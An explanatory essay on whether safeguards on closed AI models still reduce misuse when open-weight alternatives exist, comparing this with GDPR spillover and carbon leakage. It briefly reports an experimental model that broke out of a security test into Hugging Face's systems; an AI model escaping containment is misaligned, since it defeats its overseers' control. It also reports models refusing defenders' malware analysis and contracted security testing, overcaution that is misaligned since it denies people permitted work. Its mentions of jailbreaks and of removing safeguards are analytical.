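# Do safety safeguards on leading AI models matter when unrestricted alternatives exist abroad?

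## The argument that safeguards are pointless, and how to test it

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use safeguards to try to stop people from doing harm with their models. They train the models to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for abuse and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model for anyone to download, people have gained access to other capable models, many of them Chinese, that they can run on their own machines without a company monitoring their use. Critics conclude that the safeguards now achieve very little, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use another model, while the remaining users have to put up with the refusals.

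### Two layers of safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which encode all its abilities. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through an app, a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most open-weight models are not "open source", though people often call them that, because their developers withhold the training code and data.

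Developers build model-level safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. System-level safeguards surround the model and include input and output filters, usage logs, identity checks, bans and the ability to withdraw a model that turns out badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model, which people download more than three million times a month.

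Only the model-level layer can survive a download, because only that layer is in the file. A filter that ships with the weights is a separate program that the user can choose not to run. Logs and bans work only when the user reaches the model through a company's server. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, can guard the version it hosts, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that this protection is lost when someone runs the weights elsewhere.

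The safeguards trained into a model's weights are fragile, because anyone who holds the weights can change them until the model stops refusing. Casper and colleagues expect that any model's safeguards can be undone with enough work, so protective techniques can at best make removing them laborious. Thousands of text models with disabled safeguards already circulate, and abusers don't each have to do the work themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, acknowledges that one person's modified copy can reach many users.

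### The argument at full strength

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by "only several months", and Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year. So a downloadable model can probably now do whatever a leading closed model could do, but refused to do, a year ago. Its user can remove the refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. A determined abuser needs only one model that will comply, so that person is about as well off with ten strict companies and one lax one as with eleven lax ones.

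American regulators can't easily close the gap either, because much of the supply comes from China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese developers have kept releasing open models despite repeated predictions that Beijing would stop them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for "security and controllability", and Webster thinks the government has yet to settle the balance. The Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, quoted in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026), doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere.

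David Sacks, a top Trump adviser on AI according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, concludes that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". The AI researcher Andrew Ng quotes this remark with approval in his 2026 letter *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, but he would still have models refuse some requests, such as those for detailed directions for hurting oneself or others.

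The same reasoning once entered American export law. A January 2025 rule on the export of model weights, which the Trump administration abandoned that May, exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that hostile users would have "no incentive to divert" them. Some people who worry a great deal about AI risk also share the premise. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay on open models, holds that safeguards of the kind Anthropic trains into Claude offer almost no defence against open models. The essay treats this as a reason to worry more about open models, while Sacks treats it as a reason to loosen safeguards on closed ones.

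Each step of the argument is plausible for some abusers, but not necessarily for all of them. Someone who can switch to an unrestricted model won't necessarily do so, and a model that scores nearly as well on a test may be much worse at what that person wants to do.

### How much harm a safeguard prevents

Three quantities are enough for a first estimate. Let *b* be the share of harmful attempts that a safeguard stops. Let *s* be the substitution rate, the share of the people stopped who go on to use an alternative. And let *r* be how effective the alternative is for their purpose, relative to the safeguarded model. Then harm falls by

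**b × (1 − s × r)**

For example, suppose 100 attempts would each do one unit of harm without the safeguard. With *b* = 0.8, the safeguard stops 80 and lets 20 through. With *s* = 0.6, 48 of the 80 move to an alternative and 32 are abandoned. With *r* = 0.5, those 48 do 24 units of harm. The total is 20 + 24 = 44 units instead of 100, so harm falls by 56%.

Now suppose that all 80 blocked people switch and the alternative is nearly as good, so *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.9, with *b* still at 0.8. They do 72 units of harm on the alternative, which brings the total to 92, so harm falls by only 8%.

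The claim that safeguards are pointless implies that *s* × *r* is close to 1, which requires both numbers to be high. If everyone switches to a tool half as good, or half of them switch to an equally good one, the safeguard still removes 40% of the harm. The product can also exceed 1, when a refusal drives people to a tool that suits their purpose better, and the safeguard then increases the harm. Economists call *s* × *r* leakage, the part of a rule's effect that is lost because the activity moves out of the rule's reach. Leakage occurs when a carbon price pushes steelmaking abroad or an age check sends teenagers to another website.

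The formula covers only attempts that begin on the safeguarded model. The safeguard does not affect attempts that begin on the alternative. If another 100 people in the first example went straight to the weaker tool, they would do 50 units of harm with or without the safeguard. The safeguard would then reduce total harm by 56 units out of 150, or 37%.

All three quantities are hard to observe. *b* is below 1 even for careful companies, because people find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and a Google model.

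The capability gap, meaning how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one in test scores or in months, can be a poor guide to *r*. If a task is easy, a model a year behind does it just as well and *r* is 1. But *r* can be near zero even when the gap in scores is small, if the task needs a long chain of steps that only the newest models complete. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes the same distinction in a mathematical model of release decisions, noting that a substitute may be adequate for finding software flaws but useless for carrying out an intrusion without human help. Both *r* and whether a safeguard matters therefore have to be judged separately for each harm.

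Developers of open-weight models make a related comparison when they decide whether to release a model. They consider its marginal risk, which is the harm the release would add beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical biology questions relevant to weapons, and that Chinese open-weight models of the time did about as well. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add some new biological capability. Bengio and colleagues warn that such increments accumulate, so the total risk climbs even though each release may look acceptable compared with the last. Each increment also raises *r* for the safeguards on other developers' models.

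### Casual, opportunistic and determined abusers

People differ too much for a single value of *s* to describe them all. Casual abusers act on impulse with whatever is at hand, like a teenager who types a cruel request into the chatbot he uses for homework. Most would probably drop the idea after a refusal, and the few who looked further would probably settle for something free and weak. Opportunistic abusers want money or gratification and have no special skill. They will switch if a ready-made alternative is cheap and easy to find, so their *s* depends on price and effort. Determined abusers have a fixed aim and will spend time and money on it. Their *s* is close to 1, so the important question is whether they can get good results from the alternative.

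There is some support for this picture. Bengio and colleagues judge that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model. They add that taking a model down from hosting sites such as Hugging Face significantly hinders many casual abusers, though motivated ones can find another copy. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt, which concentrates their risk among well-resourced groups. But opportunistic abusers can avoid most of that work by using the modified copies already in circulation, or any service that rents out access to them.

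"Determined" also covers a wide range of abusers. Zhang collected the descriptions of abusers in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Amazon's section on weapons of mass destruction refers to "a non-subject matter expert". The start-up Magic describes an attacker with three months, $1 million of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Google DeepMind refers to state actors, and several companies don't describe an abuser. Zhang proposes to describe abusers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. In earlier work on the theft of model weights, the research institute RAND used five tiers, from amateurs to the priority operations of the most capable states. Its second tier is one skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000, who may well depend on a commercial model, while a leading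 state can probably manage without one.

The mix of abusers can matter more than any of the three quantities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that casual abusers have *s* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, that determined ones have *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.9, and that the safeguard stops 80% of attempts by both. It then removes 72% of the harm casual abusers would do and 8% of the harm determined ones would do. If casual abusers account for 95% of all harm, the overall fall is 69%. If determined abusers account for 90% of it, the fall is 14%. A safeguard can therefore be worth a lot against harassment, where many people each do some damage, and very little against a type of attack that only a few serious groups attempt. (In practice the determined are also better at getting past the safeguard in the first place, which widens the difference.)

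### Delay, detection, influence and cost

The formula is a snapshot, and four things fall outside it.

Delaying access has value even if a capability that is closed today becomes free to download next year. In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute at its own rate. At the illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers wait 1.05 years on average and have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after one year. Defenders without access wait 1.43 years on average, so a restriction holds them back longer than the attackers it targets. Commey proves that this kind of reversal occurs whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders. Opportunistic abusers, however, find almost no substitutes by themselves, so a release gives them nearly the whole capability. Commey ran the model over 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and tightly controlled access came out best in 2.5% of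 cases where opportunistic misuse was low and 38.2% where it was high. The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so the direction of the difference is more informative than the exact figures.

Delay also helps little if defenders don't use it. Commey calculates that when attackers find substitutes quickly and defenders are slow to deploy, a defender with a year's head start is protected in time in only about 11% of cases.

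A separate benefit is that a company running its own service can notice a pattern of abuse, ban the account and share what it learned. Tse and colleagues note that a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor use, spot abuse or trace an incident to its source. Someone who is refused by a closed model and then moves to an open one still leaves a record with the first company. But a careful abuser who knows about the logs has a reason to start on the open model, where the closed model's safeguards have no effect.

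Safeguards may also influence other developers and governments, and if so, *s* and *r* fall for everyone. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai is a small sign of this influence. It adapts risk procedures that assume a closed service, and recommends that open-weight developers act at lower levels of dangerous capability because they can't repair a mistake afterwards. However, a company's models may not match what it writes. Earlier in 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks, and according to The Next Web it refused none of them. Rivals without safeguards could also influence a leading closed developer to drop its own, and its model would then be a better unrestricted alternative than any now available.

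But safeguards also obstruct legitimate users. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face. Hall reports that commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code for Hugging Face's defenders, who turned to a Chinese open-weight model. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes commercial services refusing work from professional security testers even when the testers have a contract and written permission. The firm's preferred remedy is tiered access, with accountability for those who get it.

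Commey's model compares this drawback with the benefit. Other things being equal, even removable safeguards on an open-weight model are worth having if the opportunistic misuse they deter outweighs the defensive work they hinder. The baseline assumes that safeguards deter 62% of such misuse and reduce the value of defensive use by 13%. When misuse is set very low, releasing the weights with minimal restrictions does better in the model, because safeguards then deter little misuse but still hinder defenders.

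## European data and AI law, and when strict rules spread

A safeguard prevents more harm if rival companies also adopt it. Since the 1990s, scholars have studied how strict rules spread, mainly in pollution control and data protection. A firm's decision to follow a strict rule where no law requires it depends largely on whether the firm can afford to leave the strict market, and on how cheaply it can treat customers differently in different places.

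### The California effect and the Brussels effect

The term "California effect" comes from the political scientist David Vogel's book *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and other states later tightened theirs. Vogel argued that firms that faced a high standard in one place had a reason to lobby for similar rules elsewhere. As Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects*, this differs from the common explanation that building two versions of a car costs more than building one, so General Motors makes every car to the Californian standard.

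Evidence for the effect is mixed even in environmental policy, where the idea began. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined pollution control costs in US states from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". However, they studied pollution control as a whole, while California is known for its rules on car emissions. A later study of car emission standards across countries, *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found evidence consistent with the effect in developing countries that export cars and parts to stricter markets.

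The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to Europe. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can spread its rules around the world without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. Her 2020 book of the same name gives five conditions for this:

- The market must be large enough that firms would rather comply than leave it.
- The regulator must have the capacity to write workable rules and enforce them.
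- The standards must be stricter than those elsewhere, or complying with them changes nothing abroad.
- The targets must be inelastic, meaning that whatever the rule governs can't easily move out of its reach. Shoppers don't emigrate to escape a consumer law, but investors can move their money.
- The product or conduct must be non-divisible, so that making one version for Europe and another for everyone else is impossible or too expensive.

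A firm that faces a strict European rule can leave Europe, run two versions or apply the rule everywhere. It stays if its European profits exceed the cost of complying. A firm that stays applies the rule everywhere only if the cost of maintaining a second version (*D*) exceeds the profit it loses by giving the strict version to customers who aren't entitled to it (*L*). The first four conditions are mostly about whether there is a strict rule that firms can't escape, and the fifth is about *D*.

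Lawyers call this influence on firms the de facto Brussels effect. The de jure effect occurs when other governments copy the law. Either can occur without the other, and demonstrating each requires different evidence.

### Which governments copied the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, is the standard example of a strict European law whose rules spread abroad. It gives people rights over the data that companies hold about them, including the right to see it and have it erased. Companies that break the law can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

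Data privacy laws have multiplied. Greenleaf, in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, counts 172 countries with such a law by March 2025. Since Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, an average of 3.3 countries a year have followed, and the average since 2020 is 5.4. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, count 144, based on a directory of comprehensive laws kept by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

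Neither figure is a count of countries that copied the GDPR. Israel passed its privacy law in 1981 and Canada in 2000, long before the GDPR existed. The contents of the laws are better evidence of copying, and the think tank CEPA has compared them country by country. Sri Lanka modelled its 2022 act directly on the GDPR, and Kenya explicitly followed it in 2019. Japan and South Korea amended older laws to bring them closer to it. Copying may now consist mostly of such amendments. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf concludes for the first time that revisions of existing laws matter more than new ones.

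A copied law can also be weak in practice. Indonesia passed a law much like the GDPR in 2022, but in mid-2025 it still had no regulator to enforce it, according to CEPA. Egypt's law dates from 2020 and has no regulator either. India's law gives the government a long list of exemptions.

Governments had a particular reason to copy this law. The EU lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protection it judges "adequate", so a country with a weak law puts its companies' business with Europe at risk. Schwartz (2019) found that this gave the EU significant leverage, but that the EU used it in bilateral negotiations and accepted quite varied routes to adequacy. He sees the EU's power here as less unilateral than the phrase "Brussels effect" suggests.

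### Whether firms applied the GDPR outside Europe

In spring 2018 Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for users everywhere. Commentators saw this as an example of the Brussels effect. Two large studies have since looked at whether other websites did the same.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, measured what websites did rather than what they promised. Loading a page usually also contacts outside companies that supply advertising, visitor statistics or video, and these companies can collect data about the visitor. The researchers counted the outside domains that 110,706 websites contacted from May 2017 to November 2018, about 16 per site on average. They grouped the sites by where the owner and the audience were. The GDPR covers a site if either is in the EU, so it doesn't cover the group with both elsewhere, which made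 up 62% of the sample. The table shows the change in each group immediately after the law took effect.

| Website's owner | Audience | GDPR applies? | Outside domains contacted | Those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Non-EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU | Non-EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

So websites that the law didn't require to change still did, by somewhat less than a third as much as those it most clearly covered. But the change didn't last, and by November 2018 the sites in the bottom row were contacting far more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their use of cookies had also returned to its old level by October. Cookie use then fell in all four groups around the time Apple's and Mozilla's browsers began to block tracking cookies.

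The GDPR could have affected any website in the world, so the study has no control group, and Peukert and colleagues rely on the timing of the drop. They note that firms outside the EU were unsure at first whether the law covered them. Some of the 2.2% may therefore come from owners who feared a fine rather than those who found one standard cheaper than two.

Frankenreiter instead studied what websites promise in their privacy policies. He collected the policies of 693 websites every week for nearly two years and had a random sample coded by hand against nine requirements of the GDPR. By October 2018, 52 of the 150 American sites in that sample met most of the nine requirements for European visitors, but only 10 did so for Americans. On average, the sites met 2.98 of the requirements for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans.

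Many companies took extra steps to exclude Americans from these protections. Amazon rewrote its policies for Britain and Germany but left its American policy unchanged. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy, which reserved certain rights for users in Europe. In April 2018 Airbnb offered to erase any user's data on request, but by January 2019 it offered this only "in certain jurisdictions".

Frankenreiter then used the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies to test whether *D*, the cost of a second version, explained why some companies had extended the rights to Americans. If it did, a single standard should have been more common among sites with many European users and among small sites, which can't spread the cost of a second system over as many customers. But the share of European users made no significant difference, and large sites were more likely than small ones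 to treat everyone alike. Dating and adult sites were also more likely to use one standard, with an estimated 81% chance in his model, compared with about 24% for an online shop of the same size. Frankenreiter suspects that demand was the reason there, because customers of a dating site care a great deal about privacy. The largest companies may have wanted to persuade American politicians that a new law was unnecessary. Companies with motives like these can change their minds without breaking any law, as Airbnb did.

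Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They compared the policies that 177 firms showed to Americans and Europeans, and found that 75% used the same one for both. A single policy can still give the two groups different rights, as Pinterest's does, so this figure is compatible with Frankenreiter's. They also found that firms with an office in the EU gave Americans more GDPR-style protections, and that having such an office was the strongest predictor of those protections. In an interview for NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, Marotta-Wurgler suggested that European staff persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously.

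The two large studies also measured different things, which explains part of their disagreement. A company can limit a right to European residents by adding a sentence to its policy. Frankenreiter acknowledges that changes to how a website is built are harder to confine to one group of visitors, and his method would have missed them. The GDPR seems to have spread furthest where it was awkward to offer separate versions of a product, but even there the effect was small, and it was short-lived where the law didn't apply.

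### The 2022 forecast for AI

A few months before ChatGPT's release, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's theory to the AI Act, then still a proposal. They tentatively forecast that both kinds of effect were likely for parts of the Act, mainly its rules for "high-risk" systems. These systems, an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market, would have to meet new standards and pass an assessment. Among these, they thought a de facto effect was particularly likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal technology, but less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

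Their reasoning rested mostly on *D*. Some requirements affect a system so early in its development that a company would have to "fork" it and maintain two sets of technology. Selling the European version everywhere would be cheaper. They expected this for requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The proposal did not class foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, as high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Act might still affect these models, because developers would want products built on them to meet EU requirements by default. They also thought China was more likely than the United States to copy EU rules, since it had often done so before, but noted that China had already begun to write its own. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that the resulting 2023 measures on generative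 AI cover both open and closed models, but deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with the dangers specific to advanced models.

### The AI Act in late 2026

Nobody can yet test the main forecast, because the high-risk duties haven't started. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. (The same amendment added a ban on "nudification" apps.)

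The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Since August 2025, developers that offer such a model in the EU have had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts free and open-source models from most of the documentation unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of systemic-risk models, including those who publish the weights, must test them for serious dangers, reduce any they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

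A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to comply. It recommends the same core technical measures before release for open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor an open-weight model after release, and so emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. The European Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French open-weight developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list.

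For the first year the Commission couldn't punish anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Closed models meet most of the conditions

For a company like OpenAI or Google, the first three conditions hold reasonably well. Europe is a large market of paying customers, the Commission now has the power to enforce the rules, and the United States has no comparable federal law. These companies also have European offices, which were the best predictor of spillover from the GDPR.

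The fourth condition also holds, at least for ordinary customers. A European hospital or bank that wants a closed model has to buy it from the developer or an authorised cloud company, and EU law applies to either sale. A developer that leaves Europe loses these sales.

Some safeguards are less divisible than others, meaning they are harder to confine to Europe, and the same was true of privacy policies and website design. Limiting trained refusals to Europe would be expensive, because the company would have to train, test and maintain a second set of weights. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also hard to confine, because a company that runs one to comply with European law learns the result for the model it sells in every country. System-level safeguards are much easier to confine. The company already knows roughly where each user is, and can switch on a filter, an identity check or a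 complaints procedure for European accounts only. European law is therefore more likely to spread model-level safeguards and testing to the rest of the world than logging or identity checks.

### Downloadable weights and the condition that fails

If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a strong model, the product is divisible even though one file serves the whole world, because users can modify their own copies. If the developer trained extra refusals into the model to satisfy Brussels, users in Brazil and Texas would receive them too, but they could remove them after downloading it.

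Inelasticity is the condition that fails outright. The Brussels effect depends on firms losing their European customers if they don't comply. A developer of downloadable weights can leave the European market and keep its European users. They can escape the rule without emigrating, by downloading the file from a server elsewhere or getting a copy from someone who has it. The developer loses only its European revenue from its hosted service and business customers, which may not be much for a company whose main market is China.

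In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but its model weights remained available to download.

A developer can also exclude Europe through its licence. Tencent, another Chinese company, published its Hunyuan models from late 2024 under a licence that doesn't apply in the EU. That may protect Tencent from European regulators, but it does little to keep the models out of Europe. Özcan and colleagues mention that people connected with the Chinese military allegedly used open-weight models from Meta, an American company, even though Meta's licence forbade military use.

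Once inelasticity fails, the first two conditions weaken as well. The size of the European market gives the EU little leverage over a company that isn't selling there, and a fine is hard to collect from one with no European office or assets. Strict rules then become a problem themselves, because they bind only the developers the EU can reach and widen the difference between those developers' models and the rest. The web edition of *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations report by Özcan and colleagues, warns of a "two-tier system" in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open-weight ones are released with very little. The Act's text largely avoids this for the most powerful models, since its systemic-risk duties apply to both kinds. But enforcement could easily create two tiers if the Commission can reach Google but not a developer in Hangzhou.

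The EU can also influence open-weight developers through European businesses. A European company that builds a hiring tool on a Chinese model will have to meet the high-risk duties itself when they begin, which will be easier if the developer has tested and documented the model properly. Developers that want such customers therefore have a commercial reason to test and document their models, as Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw for foundation models. This incentive could improve the documentation of Chinese models, and perhaps their default behaviour. But criminals who download the weights won't try to comply with the law, so they don't need the developer's documentation.

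The de jure route would avoid the problem, since a Chinese law would bind Chinese developers wherever their users were. But the EU has less to offer in exchange than it had with the GDPR. A country that copied the GDPR could win an adequacy decision, which lets personal data flow freely from Europe. The AI Act offers no comparable access, so China would need its own reasons to pass such a law.

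## Carbon pricing, and how much industry moved away

If other countries don't adopt a strict rule, the activity it restricts may move there. Climate policy is a good place to measure this, because the EU has made heavy industry pay for its carbon dioxide since 2005, while many competitors abroad paid little or nothing. Economists expected some emissions to move abroad. They found little sign of this in the scheme's early years, but several more recent studies have found some.

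### Pollution havens and the leakage rate

According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules raise the cost of making dirty goods at home, so production shifts to countries with lax rules and the goods come back as imports. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, point out that the strict country then loses jobs without helping the climate, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted.

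Economists measure the problem with the leakage rate:

**leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the regulated area ÷ fall in emissions inside it**

*How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives an example from an economic model in which a European carbon price of $100 a tonne cuts EU emissions by 505 million tonnes a year. Emissions elsewhere rise by 200 million tonnes, so global emissions fall by 305 million tonnes. The leakage rate is 200 ÷ 505, or about 40%.

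This corresponds to *s* × *r* in the formula for safeguards. For steel, *s* is the share of lost European output that foreign mills replace, and *r* is their emissions per tonne divided by those of European mills. If the foreign mills are dirtier, *r* is above 1, and leakage could in theory exceed 100%. Part of PIK's 40% instead comes from world fuel prices, which fall when Europe burns less fossil fuel, so other countries burn more. AI has no obvious counterpart, since someone who gives up after a refusal doesn't make open-weight models cheaper for everyone else.

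### What economic models forecast

Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 forecasts from 25 modelling studies. Typical leakage rates ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. The same studies also modelled a border adjustment, which charges imports for the carbon emitted in making them. With that in place, the typical range was −5% to 15% and the mean was 6%. (A negative rate means that emissions outside the regulated area fall too.)

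A newer review of carbon markets around the world, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), found higher forecasts. Across 25 modelling studies, forecast leakage rates ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Chen et al. suggest that some of the higher figures come from models of a single sector, such as energy, which leave out adjustments in the rest of the economy.

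Even with 27% leakage, almost three quarters of the emissions reduction would remain. The forecasts also depend heavily on which countries take part. Chen and colleagues calculate that when carbon pricing covers another 10% of the world's emissions, the forecast leakage rate falls by nearly five percentage points. In one model they cite, leakage through lost competitiveness drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort.

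### What happened in Europe

The EU Emissions Trading System caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry. Each plant must hold an allowance for every tonne it emits, and companies can trade allowances, so the market sets the carbon price.

Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, used trade data to test whether the EU's emissions trading scheme had pushed production abroad. If it had, the emissions from making Europe's imports should have risen. They found no evidence that the scheme had caused such a rise.

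Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied multinational companies, which can shift production most easily because they already have plants in several countries. They compared 261 companies regulated by the scheme with 861 unregulated ones, using emissions reports for 2007–2014. If the regulated companies had moved emissions abroad, Europe's share of their total emissions should have fallen relative to its share for the unregulated companies. It didn't, and the researchers could rule out a leakage rate above 14%. The average forecast in Branger and Quirion's review is also 14%, so this result contradicts the higher forecasts but is compatible with the average one. The method would also miss business that a European company lost to a foreign rival.

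The evidence from French factories is more encouraging. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2025) estimate that regulated manufacturers there cut their emissions by 14–16% with no detectable loss of business. The manufacturers invested in cleaner production, and the study found no outsourcing to unregulated firms or markets.

However, their customers could buy elsewhere. Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms’ Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, followed all French manufacturers that import materials such as steel, aluminium and chemicals. They compared imports of goods that the scheme covers with imports of other goods from the same countries. For the average manufacturer, they estimate that the scheme raised the non-EU share of covered imports from 29.7% in 2004 to 34% in 2019. This 4.3-point rise is a shift in where imports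 came from, not a leakage rate. The effect became significant only in 2013. Naegele and Zaklan's data ended in 2011, and Coster and colleagues think the scheme was too weak before then to cause much leakage.

Two other studies suggest some leakage. *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* (Wang and Kuusi, 2024) found that the scheme had raised the carbon content of EU imports. *Carbon leakage to developing countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert) found, contrary to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, that some multinationals did move activity to developing countries.

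When Chen and colleagues pooled the more reliable studies from around the world, they found a significant effect on investment, but not on trade in goods or on where companies emitted carbon. Regulated companies tended to set up new subsidiaries outside the carbon market, especially in industries that need little heavy equipment and can move easily. A company may therefore keep its existing factory in Europe but build its next one elsewhere.

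### Why so little moved

The EU gave most industrial companies their allowances for free. According to the Brussels think tank Bruegel, free allowances covered more than 90% of industrial emissions. A company that closed its European plant would stop receiving them, so it had a financial reason to stay.

The carbon price was also very low at first. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues note that the caps for 2005–2007 were too generous and that companies couldn't save unused allowances for the next period. Many companies spent only a small part of their budgets on energy or could pass the carbon cost on to customers. Moving would have been expensive by comparison. A steelworks or cement kiln is costly to build and lasts for decades, and cement is so heavy for its price that trucking it far quickly cancels any saving.

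Small leakage under these conditions is weak evidence of what a strict rule would do. Bruegel reports that industrial emissions fell by less than 9% between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30% in the energy sector, which faced stricter rules. Free allowances kept industry in Europe partly because they put little pressure on it to cut emissions.

The EU has since cut free allowances. *Cutting Free Allocation Cuts Emissions* (Willemaers, 2025) found that plants emitted less when they received fewer free allowances from 2021. The study had no data on the same companies' plants outside the scheme, so it could neither establish nor rule out leakage. Leakage may not stay small as free allowances disappear, since the French import data show it growing as the scheme became stricter.

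### A carbon charge at the border

Since January 2026, the EU has applied its carbon price to certain imports through the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) lists these as steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. The European Commission plans for the levy to gradually replace free allowances as the main protection against leakage.

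The levy reduces what a company gains by leaving Europe, because a steelmaker that moves its mill abroad still pays for carbon on the steel it sells in Europe. In Bradford's terms, the levy ties the carbon price to European buyers, who are an inelastic target, rather than to factories, which are elastic because they can move.

In PIK's model, the levy reduces leakage from 40% to 15% and increases the global cut in emissions from 305 to 399 million tonnes. In Coster and colleagues' model of French manufacturers, a carbon price of €100 a tonne reduced the carbon content of the manufacturers' materials by 0.42%. Adding the levy increased that reduction to 3.07%, but made manufactured goods 1.42% more expensive instead of 0.87%.

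A foreign company can avoid the levy by turning steel into a simple product before shipping it. On 1 December 2026, EU negotiators agreed to extend the levy to 417 such products from 2028. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports that this would raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion. The Council and Parliament still have to formally adopt the deal.

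### Whether other countries copied the carbon price

Importers can deduct a carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. A foreign government can therefore let its exporters pay the EU, or charge them itself and keep the money.

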